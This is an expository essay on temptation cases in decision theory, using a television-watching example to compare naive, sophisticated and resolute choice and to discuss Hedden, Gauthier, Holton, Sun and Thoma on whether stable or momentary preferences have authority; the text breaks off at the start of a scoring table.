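# Which Preferences Speak for an Agent When Preferences Change: Temptation and the Authority of Stable Preferences

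## The temptation case and the question it raises

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, a temptation case is one where a person's ranking of her options reverses for a short, foreseeable time and then reverts, although she learns nothing relevant in between. For example, a dieter plans to refuse dessert, wants it when the waiter offers it, and afterwards wishes she had refused. Her stable preference is the one she holds before and after the temptation, and her momentary preference is the contrary one she holds only while tempted. Many people would say that the stable preference is the one that is really hers and that she should therefore act on it, but philosophers dispute both claims.

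Decision theory, in which the dispute arose, describes people largely by their preference rankings, which order options from most to least wanted. "A ≻ B" means that a person strictly prefers A to B, and is not merely indifferent between them. Theorists usually assume that a ranking is complete (it covers every pair of options) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C). A ranking does not show how strongly she prefers one option to another, or why. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, stresses that "preference" in decision theory is a catch-all term, covering both mere likings and considered judgements about what is best. The notation is the same whether a person craves a second biscuit or has concluded on reflection that she ought to have one.

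### One episode or two

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma 2017) gives a standard example. Someone likes to stream a television show during her afternoon coffee break, and three outcomes are possible. In O0 she watches nothing and gets all her work done, but the break is boring. In O1 she watches one episode, enjoys the break and still gets her work done. In O2 she watches two episodes and does not finish her work. She ranks the outcomes as follows.

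| Time | Ranking |
|---|---|
| t1, as the break begins | O1 ≻ O0 ≻ O2 |
| t2, after the first episode | O2 ≻ O1 ≻ O0 |
| t3, after the second episode | O1 ≻ O0 ≻ O2 |

She has at most two decisions to make. At t1 she either leaves the show alone, which gives her O0, or starts the first episode. If she starts it, then at t2 she either stops, which gives her O1, or continues, which gives her O2. In the table, only O2 changes position, moving from the bottom of her ranking to the top and then back down. O1 stays above O0 throughout.

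Other writers give examples with the same structure. Gold's agent wants one biscuit with her coffee and would rather have none than two, but after eating the first she wants a second. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes wanting five minutes on social media while knowing that once he has logged on he will want thirty, and that he will regret the thirty as soon as he logs off. He adds cases with more at stake, including a gambler who becomes willing to lose far more money the moment he sits down at the poker table.

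The reversal can have different causes. One well-studied cause is the way people discount the future. A reward seems more valuable as it gets closer, so a small early reward can temporarily seem better than a larger later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers one more trivial indulgence. In the television example, the trigger is having just watched an episode. The puzzle requires only that her ranking flips, that she can foresee the flip, and that the ranking later flips back.

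### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

How should she choose at t1, knowing all this? Decision theorists distinguish three policies, and each takes her to a different outcome.

A naive agent treats every path through the decision as open to her and starts on the one she now likes best. The viewer likes O1 best, so she starts the first episode meaning to stop after it. At t2 she prefers O2 to O1, so she watches the second. She ends with O2, which she ranked last when she began and ranks last again afterwards. Her mistake is to plan without taking into account how she knew her preferences would change.

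A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from her later decision. She correctly predicts that at t2 she would go on watching, and concludes that starting the first episode would in effect be choosing O2. Her real choice at t1 is therefore between O2 and O0, and because she prefers O0, she doesn't start the show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry illustrates this policy with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and sail home. He foresees that their song would make him stay on their island for good, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He gets home with some humiliation, which he prefers to never getting home.

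Skipping the first episode keeps the viewer from acting on her later preference, as the mast did for Ulysses, but she misses the whole show. With more notice, she might find a way to restrain herself that sacrifices less. Pettigrew adds a moment before t1 at which the agent can install an app that will log him off after five minutes. Gold's biscuit-eater can give away the rest of the packet, or bet a colleague that she will stop at one. In these forms of self-binding, the agent arranges in advance to block or outweigh her later preference. A sophisticated agent will use such a device if its drawbacks matter less to her than the advantage of O1 over O0. She then gets O1 with those drawbacks, which is still less than she wanted.

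A resolute agent adopts the plan she prefers at the outset and carries it out even though her preference changes along the way. The viewer decides to watch one episode, watches it, and at t2 switches off even though she now prefers to continue. Only the resolute viewer gets O1 without any further sacrifice. Edward McClennen, the philosopher most closely associated with resolute choice, argued that this can be the rational policy.

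It's less clear that the policy makes sense. The *Decision Theory* entry raises the doubt that choosing against one's all-things-considered preference "would seem to defy the very notion of preference." If the viewer cares about keeping to her plans, the objection runs, a proper description of her outcomes should include whether she does so. But if this mattered enough to make her rank O1 first again at t2, she would simply be doing what she then preferred, and she would no longer be tempted. Resolute choice is a distinct policy only if she stops while still ranking O2 first. Its defender therefore needs an account of preference that allows her to do this.

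### What is odd about watching nothing

Sophisticated choice keeps the viewer from the outcome she ranks last at t1 and t3, but O0 is a strange result for a clear-headed person. At t1 and t3 she ranks O1 first and O0 second, and at t2 she ranks O1 second and O0 last. She ends up with O0 even though she prefers O1 to it at all three times. Gold calls the corresponding result in the biscuit case perverse. Thoma argues that the viewer forgoes the first episode to avoid an outcome she could have avoided without that sacrifice if she had been able to stop.

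Pettigrew's version makes the oddity clearer because it gives the agent's rankings separately for the case where he logs on and the case where he doesn't. If he never logs on, his preferences never change. Likewise, in the television example, the viewer who skips the first episode ranks O1 first all afternoon but settles for her second choice, out of caution about a preference she never comes to have.

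This is a reason against O0, but not yet a reason to stop after one episode. She ranks O1 and O2 differently at different times, and by t2 she can no longer choose to watch nothing. Someone who sides with the momentary preference can accept that O0 was a poor result for the sophisticated viewer and still hold that, once she has watched one episode and can watch another, she has no reason to stop. Answering this objection requires a reason to give her ranking at t1 and t3 more authority than her ranking at t2.

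### Cases that look like temptation

Suppose that during the first episode the viewer gets a message cancelling the afternoon's deadline. She now prefers to watch a second episode because she would no longer be giving anything up. This is an ordinary response to news, and nobody would urge her to stick to her earlier ranking. In a temptation case, by contrast, she could have predicted at t1 exactly what she would want at t2. Her return to her original preference also suggests that she hasn't learned anything, since people don't normally unlearn things when an episode ends. Real cases can be less clear, since a viewer might insist that the first episode taught her how good the show is. But if that were why her preference changed, one would expect her to go on thinking the second episode was worth the lost work, and in Thoma's example she doesn't.

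Giving in to temptation need not be akrasia either, the Greek term philosophers use for acting freely and intentionally against what one now judges best. Acting against a judgement one used to hold is only a change of mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains. A viewer who thinks at t2 that she ought to stop and work, but presses play anyway, is akratic. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that temptation frequently works in another way, "by corrupting one's judgement". On his account, the viewer temporarily comes to think that a second episode is the better choice, which Holton calls a judgement shift. This makes the problem harder, because nothing in her current assessment of the options favours stopping.

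Holton therefore distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia. He defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later, and he calls her weak-willed when those inclinations lead her to revise it unreasonably. If her judgement has changed by the time she acts, she can be weak-willed without being akratic. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton thinks this is what usually happens in everyday temptation, but that in addiction the person typically acts against a judgement that hasn't changed.

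People also fail to carry out plans they never gave up. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler (2024) describes a morning on which he has decided to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, reformats his bibliography and stares at the shelves, all while thinking that he is getting on with the paper. He never decides to do something else instead. He calls this "temptation to violation" and traces it to the slack in most decisions. A plan to finish a section, for example, does not specify how many cups of coffee are too many. A plan to take "a short break" has much more slack than a plan to watch exactly one episode. A viewer who planned only a short break could drift through two episodes without ever ranking O2 above O1, and so would have no momentary preference to set against the stable one.

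Schwenkler also uses the word "temptation" differently from how it is used here. For him it is pejorative, and a person who succumbs has by definition acted without good reason. Defining temptation in terms of rankings leaves open whether the person had good reason, which is necessary if the question is whether the momentary preference might sometimes be the better guide.

Finally, some changes of preference last. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a person who prefers life without children may adopt a child and from then on prefer being a parent. She does not return to her earlier ranking, so the contrast between a stable and a momentary preference does not apply to her.

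### Three questions

Three questions about the viewer at t2 are easy to confuse. The first is what it is rational for her to do. The second is which of her two preferences is authoritative, meaning which one expresses what she values. The third is which preference other people should count as her good when they can help or hinder her. An answer to one need not answer the others.

The slide from what an agent values to what it is rational for her to do is the most tempting, because some philosophers do connect the two. On what Pettigrew calls the true self approach, the wish to stay online comes from some baser urge and has no normative force, so rationality requires the agent to log off. Thoma describes a related possibility. If the viewer's underlying desires throughout favour watching only one episode, and her ranking at t2 merely misrepresents them, then stopping is rational because it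 serves those desires. Both arguments assume that the momentary preference fails to express what the agent values, and that rationality requires serving her values even when her current preferences favour something else. A theorist who judges rationality by the agent's preferences at the time of action can accept the first assumption and reject the second, and so hold that watching the second episode is rational even though it is out of keeping with her values.

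One can also defend stopping without taking any view about her values. McClennen defends resolute choice because it gets the viewer O1 when sophisticated choice would get her O0, and she prefers O1 to O0 at every point. He does not need to claim that the ranking at t1 is more truly hers. Gold argues that a tempted person can ask what she should do as the agent of this moment or as a person who exists over time. On this view, either resisting or giving in can be instrumentally rational (a good way of serving her ends), depending on which of the two she identifies with.

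A preference can also be stable without being authoritative. Thoma mentions a woman who makes a well-informed decision to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may better express what she cares about, even if she later returns to her first view.

Even if a colleague is right that the viewer values her work above a second episode, it does not follow that he may take the remote out of her hand. As Pettigrew notes, many theorists of autonomy hold that removing a person's options reduces her autonomy, particularly when she would have chosen one of them.

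Her approval afterwards does not settle the matter either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the person, once she knows how it worked, is happy with both the influence and the decision. The colleague would probably pass this test at t3. But so would a government that used subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child, provided he came to love the child and was glad of the result. Pettigrew, who takes this problem from work by L. A. Paul and Sunstein, thinks such pressure is plainly incompatible with the man's autonomy, whatever he says about it later.

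## Why the preference held at the time of action is thought to govern

The viewer has finished one episode and the next is about to start. She now ranks O2 (two episodes) above O1 (one), and it is too late for O0 (none). On the usual theory of rational choice, she should keep watching. Defenders of this answer rely on a view about what instrumental rationality is, so they do not need to show that her momentary preference is more truly hers than her stable one.

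### Serving the ends one has now

Instrumental rationality is about serving one's ends, but decision theory has no separate place for ends, so most theorists use preferences over outcomes in their place. Thoma, in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, calls this assumption preference-based instrumental rationality and notes that theorists seldom argue for it. The assumption supports watching the second episode, because at t2 the viewer prefers O2 to O1, can have either, and would frustrate no preference she then holds by choosing O2.

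An obvious objection is that this ignores the viewer's other preferences, since she wanted to stop after one episode a little earlier and will soon wish she had. Thoma answers that an agent need not care what she wanted earlier or will want later, and that if she does care, her present ranking already reflects that concern. If the viewer hates the thought of regretting a wasted afternoon, this counts against O2. A strong enough dread of regret would have kept O1 on top, but in the example she now prefers O2. A requirement to give her earlier and later preferences still more weight would make her serve ends she does not have. Thoma allows that rationality might include such a requirement, but it would not be an instrumental one.

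Ordinary changes of mind also suggest that the current preference governs. Someone who planned to eat at one restaurant but now prefers another goes to the other, and nobody thinks she owes anything to her earlier preference. We also do not owe it to other people to serve preferences they have dropped. Thoma imagines a farmer who helps his neighbour with the harvest on the understanding that the neighbour will help him in return. Before that day comes, he takes a dislike to the neighbour and decides he would rather work alone. It would be bizarre for the neighbour to turn up and help him against his will. If the neighbour does not have to act on the farmer's earlier preference, it is hard to see why the farmer should have to.

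Philosophers describe a person who follows a preference only because she used to hold it as submitting to "the dead hand of the past". In moral philosophy, critics make a related charge of "rule-worship" against rule utilitarians, who recommend following the rules that do the most good overall. The critics ask why anyone should follow such a rule on an occasion when breaking it would do more good. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, raise the same worry about being resolute because resoluteness is usually beneficial. They speak of trait-worship and habit-worship, and one could equally speak of plan-worship. The viewer planned to stop so that she would get her work done. But she knows this at t2 and still ranks O2 first, so if she stops merely because she planned to, she seems to treat the plan as mattering in its own right.

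These arguments favour the ranking at t2 only because t2 is when she acts, and they do not show which ranking expresses what she values. The farmer's ordinary change of mind is also an imperfect comparison, since he does not expect to like his neighbour again within the hour. A viewer who knows that her old ranking will soon return has some reason to doubt that she has changed her mind. But this doubt gives her a reason to stop only if her rankings at other times affect what she should do now.

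### Hedden's time slices

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden defends a theory on which all the basic demands of rationality concern the agent as she is at one time, or a single "time slice" of her. He sets out two principles. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not directly depend on her attitudes at other times. Her past can still matter through its effects on her present state of mind, as when she remembers something. According to Impartiality, her beliefs about what she thinks at other times should play the same role in her reasoning as her beliefs about what other people think.

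This sounds too permissive. Hedden describes a physicist, Frank, who switches from one interpretation of quantum mechanics to another during the day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational in a way that physicists who disagree with one another do not. Hedden agrees that Frank goes wrong, but denies that his mistake is disagreeing with his earlier self. The physicists may reasonably differ because they have different evidence, but Frank's evidence is the same all day, so at some hours he must believe something it doesn't support.

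One of Hedden's arguments for the theory uses a puzzle about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we can use each duplicate's present evidence to work out what she ought to believe, without settling that dispute. Hedden infers that the requirements of rationality should not refer to who is identical to whom over time. He also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, and that this perspective consists of one's present mental state.

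That paper is about belief, and the viewer's case differs because it concerns preference. Some of Frank's opinions are irrational given his evidence, but it is much less clear that anything comparable makes it irrational to prefer a second episode. Each of the viewer's rankings may therefore be faultless at the time she holds it. If so, a time-slice theorist has no grounds to criticise her for acting at t2 on the ranking she has then.

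Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, addresses the fact that such people foreseeably do worse. He calls a sequence of actions tragic if, at every time, the agent prefers some other sequence that she could have performed. His example, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each donation looks best to him when he makes it, whatever he does at the other time. But the two cancel out, and at both ages he would rather keep all the money than make both. By Hedden's definition, the viewer who cautiously watches nothing also follows a tragic sequence, because she prefers O1 to O0 at t1, t2 and t3. Watching two episodes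 is not tragic, since that is what she likes best at t2.

Many philosophers think that preferences leading to such results must be irrational. Hedden replies that they are judging the whole sequence of acts. On his account, a person's options at a given moment are only the decisions she can make at that moment, and "ought" applies to those decisions and never to a sequence. Each decision can therefore be right when she makes it even though the sequence goes badly. Hedden discusses a professor who would do best to accept an invitation to write a review and then write it, but who believes that if he accepts he will never write it. He ought to decline. Likewise, a viewer who believes at t1 that she would not stop ought to decide against starting. If she starts anyway and reaches t2, she ought to decide to continue.

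Hedden compares this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. People commonly accept that neither prisoner need be irrational, and they do not blame the pair, since the pair is not an agent that makes choices. Hedden thinks we should treat the nobleman at 20 and at 60 the same way.

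Hedden leaves some room for criticizing the professor. If weakness of will is a failure of rationality, the professor may be at fault for being unable to control his later self through his present decisions. He may also be too pessimistic on poor evidence. But if his evidence is good and doesn't result from his own past irrationality, he can miss the best result without deserving criticism. In a footnote, Hedden mentions that one might instead conclude from the tragic cases that rationality requires the ability to bind one's later self by deciding. He doesn't adopt this conclusion, but it is close to what defenders of resolute choice believe.

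Other philosophers object that the theory leaves out reasoning, which takes time. Podgorski (2016) defends the possibility of norms that govern how attitudes change over time. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, concedes that there might be requirements on processes such as reasoning, but only ones that derive from more basic requirements on the agent at a single time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) proposes at least one norm across time, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. Even if these critics are right, their objections offer the viewer little guidance. A norm to fill in plans would require someone who intends "a short break" to settle how short, but it would not require a viewer with a definite plan to watch one episode to keep that plan when she no longer wants to.

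### Judging the strategy instead of the act

Some philosophers share the instrumental starting point and still think that the viewer should stop. They want to show this without claiming that her ranking at t1 has more authority than her ranking at t2. In one of the best-known attempts, *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier supposes that a person's aim is for her life to go as well as possible, and asks how this aim relates to her reasons for acting on a particular occasion. The relation may be indirect, because people sometimes serve their aims best by not consulting them afresh at every moment. Gauthier therefore proposes to assess whole strategies of deliberation by how well they serve the agent, and to call an act rational if it conforms to the best strategy. Philosophers call this a two-tier view.

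His original case concerns two farmers like Thoma's, except that neither changes his mind. The farmer whose crop ripens first wants help but would rather not return it. His neighbour foresees this and stays at home, so each harvests alone, although both would prefer to help each other. They would both gain if the first farmer could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the favour, but he can't do that if he expects to have no reason to keep his word.

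Gauthier proposes a test for someone who must now decide whether to keep an assurance. That person compares how well he will do if he keeps it with how well he would have done if he had never given it. If keeping it would leave him worse off, he may do as he likes. Otherwise he should keep it. The first farmer's assurance easily passes, since helping in return for help is better for him than harvesting alone.

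Thoma shows that the same test works for resolutions. Suppose the viewer resolved at t1 to watch one episode, and that without a resolution she would have been sophisticated and watched nothing. At t2 she compares O1, which she gets by keeping the resolution, with O0, which she would have got by never making it. She still prefers O1 to O0, so she should switch off. The comparison is ingenious because it uses only her ranking at t2, and it leaves out the outcome that tempts her.

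The result of Gauthier's test depends heavily on what the viewer would have done without a resolution. Suppose a naive viewer would have drifted into watching both episodes. At t2 she compares O1 with O2 and finds that keeping her resolution leaves her worse off than never having made it, so the test permits the second episode. The test therefore supports the resolutions of people who would otherwise have stayed away from the television, but not those of people who would have given in.

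Letting O0 decide the matter also seems odd, because at t2 the viewer has already enjoyed the first episode and nothing she does now can take it away from her. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate how much their intentions accomplish. Someone who merely intends to do something could still decide otherwise, and so does not really get the benefits of a commitment. The viewer's resolution, unlike the ropes that bound Ulysses, does not remove any of her options.

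Thoma's main objection, which she thinks defeats every view of this kind, is that changing preferences provide no fixed standard for judging strategies. In the farmers' case, each man's preferences stay the same throughout, so they provide a fixed standard for deciding which strategy serves him best. But the viewer's preferences change, so if they are the standard, a strategy that is best by her ranking at t1 may not be best by her ranking at t2. Applying the test to two possible resolutions shows that it gives different results at the two times.

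| Resolution | By her ranking at t1 | By her ranking at t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch one episode | O1 ≻ O0: keep it | O1 ≻ O0: keep it |
| Watch two episodes | O0 ≻ O2: don't keep it | O2 ≻ O0: keep it |

At t2, the tempted viewer would prefer a strategy that had let her resolve to watch two episodes and then do so. Gauthier's strategy rules this out because of how she ranks O0 and O2 at t1. She therefore does not regard his strategy as the best one, so a view on which she should follow the strategy she considers best gives her no reason to follow his.

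A defender might reply that a strategy must be one she could have adopted at the start, and that at t1 no clear-headed viewer would have planned to watch two episodes. That is true, but it gives the evaluation at t1 a special role in deciding what she should do at t2, and the two-tier view was meant to avoid having to defend that role.

### Just this one exception

In 1997 Gauthier tried another approach to temptation, which Thoma also examines. He noticed that temptation usually affects only preferences about what is close at hand. While the viewer longs for a second episode today, she may still prefer to watch only one at tomorrow's coffee break. Gauthier calls these preferences about similar but distant choices "vanishing point" preferences. They seem to give the two-tier view the fixed standard it lacked, because the viewer holds them even while she is tempted. By her own preferences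 at t2, always resisting is much better than always giving in. So perhaps her best strategy is to ignore her preferences about what is near and act on her vanishing point preferences.

Thoma replies that the viewer has a third strategy, which is to resist at every coffee break except this one. At t2 she likes this strategy best, because it gives her the second episode today and the finished work on all other days. To exclude it, Gauthier must assume that she is committed to treating similar choices alike. She may well be, but instrumental rationality doesn't require this commitment, and someone without it can always choose a strategy that makes an exception for a particular date. Even if people who refuse to make exceptions generally do better in life, at t2 she will prefer to refuse all exceptions but this one.

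"Just this once" sounds suspicious partly because giving in today may make the viewer likely to give in tomorrow. If it does, she may not be able to resist every time but this one. Richard Holton, whose definition of a resolution fits the viewer's plan, discusses this idea in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* A smoker could use her wish to quit against her wish for the next cigarette if she believed both that resisting it would lead her to give up for good and that smoking it would mean she never did. But Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe both, because refusing the first cigarette is easy compared with refusing all the later ones, and many people quit only after several failed attempts.

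The causal reply has a further drawback in the viewer's case. If she believed at t2 that a second episode today would make her lose many future afternoons, she would take that into account in ranking her options. She might then rank O1 first, in which case she would no longer be tempted. If she still ranked O2 first, she would think the episode was worth the risk to those afternoons.

### Not reopening the question

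The viewer has to reconsider her resolution before she can revise it, and Holton himself argues that it can be rational not to reconsider. His example is a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up at some point soon. It would be silly for her to forgo this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but it seems unreasonable to smoke it if she has resolved to stop today. The resolution alone seems to change what is reasonable for her to do. But this looks like what philosophers call bootstrapping, in which a person creates a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it.

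Holton responds that a resolution gives its owner a reason not to reopen the question, at least when the desire prompting her to reopen it is the one she made the resolution to defeat. If she does reopen it, the earlier resolution becomes one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. He illustrates the difference with a perverse god who punishes people for every correct long division. The people could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would make them irrational, or they could avoid doing long division, which would be inconvenient but sane. Someone who avoids reconsidering a resolution is like the people who avoid long division.

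On this view, the viewer at t2 presses the off switch without asking whether another episode would be nice. She doesn't deliberate, so she isn't acting against the result of any deliberation. Holton thinks this must be an ingrained habit, since anyone who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. He thinks it also takes effort, and argues that willpower is a distinct faculty, rather like a muscle, which people can strengthen or tire out.

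Holton's proposal makes sense of much everyday self-control, but it is less clear that it justifies stopping in the television case. By t2 the viewer's ranking has already reversed, whether or not she dwells on it, so it is unclear why she should avoid a question whose answer would get her what she now prefers. Holton says that people with such habits generally do better, in the sense of achieving their long-term goals. This is another two-tier defence, with a tendency in place of a strategy. Thoma's objection applies to it unless those long-term goals already have more authority than the momentary preference.

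Even a time-slice theorist can advise against reconsidering some decisions. Liberman quotes Hedden as saying that if a person's intentions are usually rational, and her urges to reconsider often come from temptation, it will be rational for her not to reopen deliberation unless she has strong evidence that this case is different. This is sensible advice for someone who doubts her own judgement. It relies on her present evidence about her present state, so it involves no duty to her past self. But it assumes that temptation leads her into mistakes, and acting on the preference she has at t2 is no mistake if that preference is itself the standard.

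Holton also has to say when one should reconsider a resolution. Under his provisional rules, as Cohen and Handfield list them, it is rational to tend not to reconsider when one faces the very temptation the resolution was meant to overcome, or when one's judgement will be worse than it was before. It is rational to tend to reconsider when the original reasons no longer hold, when circumstances differ importantly from what one expected, or when one's earlier reasoning contained an important mistake. Cohen and Handfield object that both sets of conditions can hold at once. If the first episode turns out to be far better than the viewer expected, she has new information and also faces the temptation she foresaw. She would then act on a rational tendency whether or not she reconsidered, and they conclude that this makes rational action too easy.

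### Whether a second intention helps

Liberman doubts that a resolution, as Holton conceives it, would even work. In Holton's later work, a resolution is a pair of intentions. The viewer intends to stop after one episode, and to protect that intention, she also intends not to reconsider it. Critics had already asked why temptation would not undermine both intentions, and Liberman develops their suspicion into an argument.

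The argument starts from the idea that temptation makes it seem to a person that she has a reason to do the tempting thing. It adds a principle about means and ends: if someone seems to have a reason to pursue an end, and there is only one rational way to pursue it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. In the example, a viewer intends to stop after one episode and has a protective intention not to reconsider. Once tempted, she seems to have a reason to watch a second episode. To do that deliberately, she must intend to do it, and she can't rationally intend to continue while intending to stop. She therefore has to give up the intention to stop, which means reconsidering it. Since it would be irrational to reconsider while intending not to, she also seems to have a reason to give up the protective intention, and this reason is exactly as strong as her apparent reason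 to watch the episode.

Adding a third intention to guard the second only repeats the problem. Willpower doesn't clearly help either. If the viewer has too little willpower to protect her intention to stop, and the same temptation threatens her intention not to reconsider just as strongly, there is no general reason to expect her to have more willpower to protect that second intention. Liberman claims that the second intention adds no reliable protection of its own, though people with such resolutions may still resist on particular occasions because they have other sources of strength.

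She instead proposes replacing the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often act rationally against their desires, as when someone who would love a day at the beach goes to work. The viewer can therefore reconsider without first giving up this desire, which breaks the chain. Liberman adds that desires come in degrees, which would explain why some resolutions are firmer than others. This has some appeal as an account of how people resist, but it doesn't show that resisting is rational when the tempting preference is stronger. If the viewer's desire to stand firm is weaker than her desire for the episode, she can have both desires and still rank O2 first.

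### Resolutions as promises

A bolder answer is that a resolution gives a person a new reason to act. Sun, in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues for this by comparing resolutions with promises. Sun also describes someone who resolves to watch one television episode before writing, but then, because of a cliffhanger, comes to think she has most reason to keep watching. Sun thinks the general benefits of planning can't explain what is wrong with continuing, because a single lapse rarely destroys those benefits. If the resolution is itself a reason to stop, then the viewer has overlooked a reason and is mistaken about what she has most reason to do.

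Sun compares resolutions to promises because both let people rely on what someone will do later. A promise to collect a friend from the airport lets the friend plan the rest of the day. A resolution to watch one episode lets the viewer start the show in good conscience and set aside less time for writing tomorrow. On a theory Sun takes from T. M. Scanlon, breaking a promise is wrong because the promiser has deliberately led someone to rely on it. Sun suggests that a viewer who gives in and keeps watching is just as careless with her own expectations as a promise-breaker is with someone else's.

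Sun also replies to the bootstrapping worry by comparing resolutions to promises, which can give reasons even though people can make foolish ones. A promise to collect a friend from the airport lapses if her flight never leaves, and a resolution can likewise lapse when circumstances change. Other reasons can also outweigh a resolution. If a friend who has just been through a break-up wants company for an evening of television, the viewer may watch several episodes with her without being irrational.

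The analogy is imperfect, though, because the person to whom I make a promise can release me from it. Liberman notes that some philosophers doubt for this reason that people can bind themselves by promises to themselves. At t2 the viewer is both the maker and the recipient of the promise, and she would be glad to release herself. Thoma's farmer, who no longer wants his neighbour's help, has in effect done the same.

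The larger difficulty is the weight of the new reason. Someone might resolve to watch television instead of working on her manuscript, knowing that she ought to work. Sun accepts that even this resolution gives her a reason to watch, but says it is too weak to make watching rational. Sun then has to explain why the reason to stop after one episode is strong enough to defeat the pull of the cliffhanger. The explanation is that the resolution to stop has agential authority, Bratman's term for an attitude's standing to settle where the agent herself stands, while a preference brought on by temptation does not. That may be right, but then the argument succeeds only if the resolution already speaks for the viewer in a way that her momentary preference doesn't, and that claim still needs its own argument.

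If temptation has changed the viewer's judgement about what is best, she acts against that judgement by keeping her resolution, which is akrasia. Sun also accepts this consequence, which many philosophers would resist, and replies that akrasia can be the more rational course when the judgement is wrong. Someone with anorexia who decides not to eat a piece of cake, and then eats it, may be responding to her real reasons better than if she had stuck to her decision. The reply is plausible in that case because the decision is so clearly mistaken, but whether the viewer's judgement at t2 is mistaken is still in dispute.

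### Thoma's dilemma

The difficulties with Gauthier's proposals illustrate a dilemma that Thoma raises against instrumental arguments for resisting temptation. She directs it at two-tier views and at the idea that a person's time slices cooperate. Such arguments depend on a standard by which stopping is better for the viewer, and that standard either changes when she is tempted or stays the same.

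If her preferences are the standard, the standard changes when they do. By t2 it favours O2 and whatever strategy or habit would have led her there. Taking the standard to be something deeper, such as the underlying desires and concerns that a preference might misrepresent, avoids this problem only if those concerns don't also shift at t2.

If instead her underlying concerns favour watching only one episode throughout the afternoon, stopping already serves her ends, and she doesn't need Gauthier's test or a bargain with her earlier self to justify it. As Thoma says, she is instrumentally rational as long as she refrains from the second episode, however she manages it. She still has to get herself to stop, and Holton's habit of not reconsidering could be very useful for that.

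Thoma prefers to treat underlying desires as the standard. People normally explain their preferences by pointing to something they want, such as getting their work done, and they sometimes realise that a considered preference did not reflect everything they cared about. She accepts that, on this view, there is no longer any general proof that people should resist temptation. Instrumental rationality does not determine what people should desire, so a viewer whose desires really do favour two episodes at t2 makes no instrumental mistake in watching them.

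The viewer's dilemma has an exception if several rankings fit her concerns equally well at the same moment. The discussion so far has assumed that only one does. She cares about the show and about her work, and these concerns may not determine whether the second episode is worth the unfinished work. In that case, her rankings at t1 and t2 would both be permissible throughout the afternoon. Both put O1 above O0, however, so watching nothing is definitely worse for her than watching one episode.

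A two-tier argument can help in this case. If the viewer always acts on whichever permissible ranking she happens to have, and foresees that she will, she ends up with O0. She avoids O0 if she keeps to one permissible ranking, or acts as if she did. Since she began by ranking O1 highest, she then watches one episode and stops. Thoma's earlier objection no longer applies, because the viewer's concerns at t2 leave open whether two episodes would be better, so she can stick to her resolution without acting against them.

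This is a reason to have a steady ranking, not a reason to favor the one she holds at t1. If she had ranked O2 first all afternoon, she could have watched both episodes and served her concerns equally well. Thoma regards the exception as a special case that fits only some real temptations, and she isn't sure that the idea of several equally good rankings is coherent. Her dissertation, *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017), argues a related point, that the core requirements of decision theory, including the requirement to choose what one most prefers, bind only people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time.

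## Stable preferences as better evidence of what the agent cares about

If a person's preferences can fail to reflect what she cares about, the viewer's ranking at t2 may be a mistake, and she has an ordinary instrumental reason to ignore it. This gives her stable preference a modest authority, because her ranking at t1 and t3 would be the better guide to what she still cares about at t2, though she would owe nothing to her earlier self.

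### How a preference can be mistaken

If underlying desires and concerns are the standard, as Thoma prefers, then a preference summarises how well the outcomes serve them. It can leave a concern out or give it the wrong weight. Someone might choose a flat for its light and realise on the way home that she had forgotten how much she hates long commutes. Her preference had failed to reflect one of her concerns, though the concerns themselves had not changed.

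Thoma suggests that temptation may work similarly. Because the reversal is temporary, it could be evidence that tempted people never stop wanting to be temperate and are only "momentarily confused about what they really want". The viewer would then care about her work at t2 as much as she did at t1, although her ranking no longer showed it.

A short-lived preference is plausibly more suspect than a lasting one because concerns such as caring about one's job usually change slowly, while moods and surroundings can change within minutes. A ranking that appears for half an hour and then vanishes therefore looks more like a distortion caused by mood or surroundings than a real change of concern. The strength of this evidence depends on how often real changes vanish just as quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten distortions fade within an hour, but only three in ten real changes do.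 If the viewer initially thinks the two explanations equally likely, knowing that her preference will fade within the hour should make her think a distortion three times as likely as a real change. She can reason this way at t2 because she can foresee that her old ranking will return.

However, some real concerns come and go quickly. A thirsty person wants water far more than she did an hour ago and will stop wanting it once she has drunk some, but we don't think she was confused to want it.

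### Two weightings of work and fun

A numerical example shows why we can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right. Suppose the viewer cares only about work and fun, and we score each outcome on both. The scores are invented and do not come from Thoma.

| Outcome | Work | Fun | Total with equal weights | Total with fun weighted four times |
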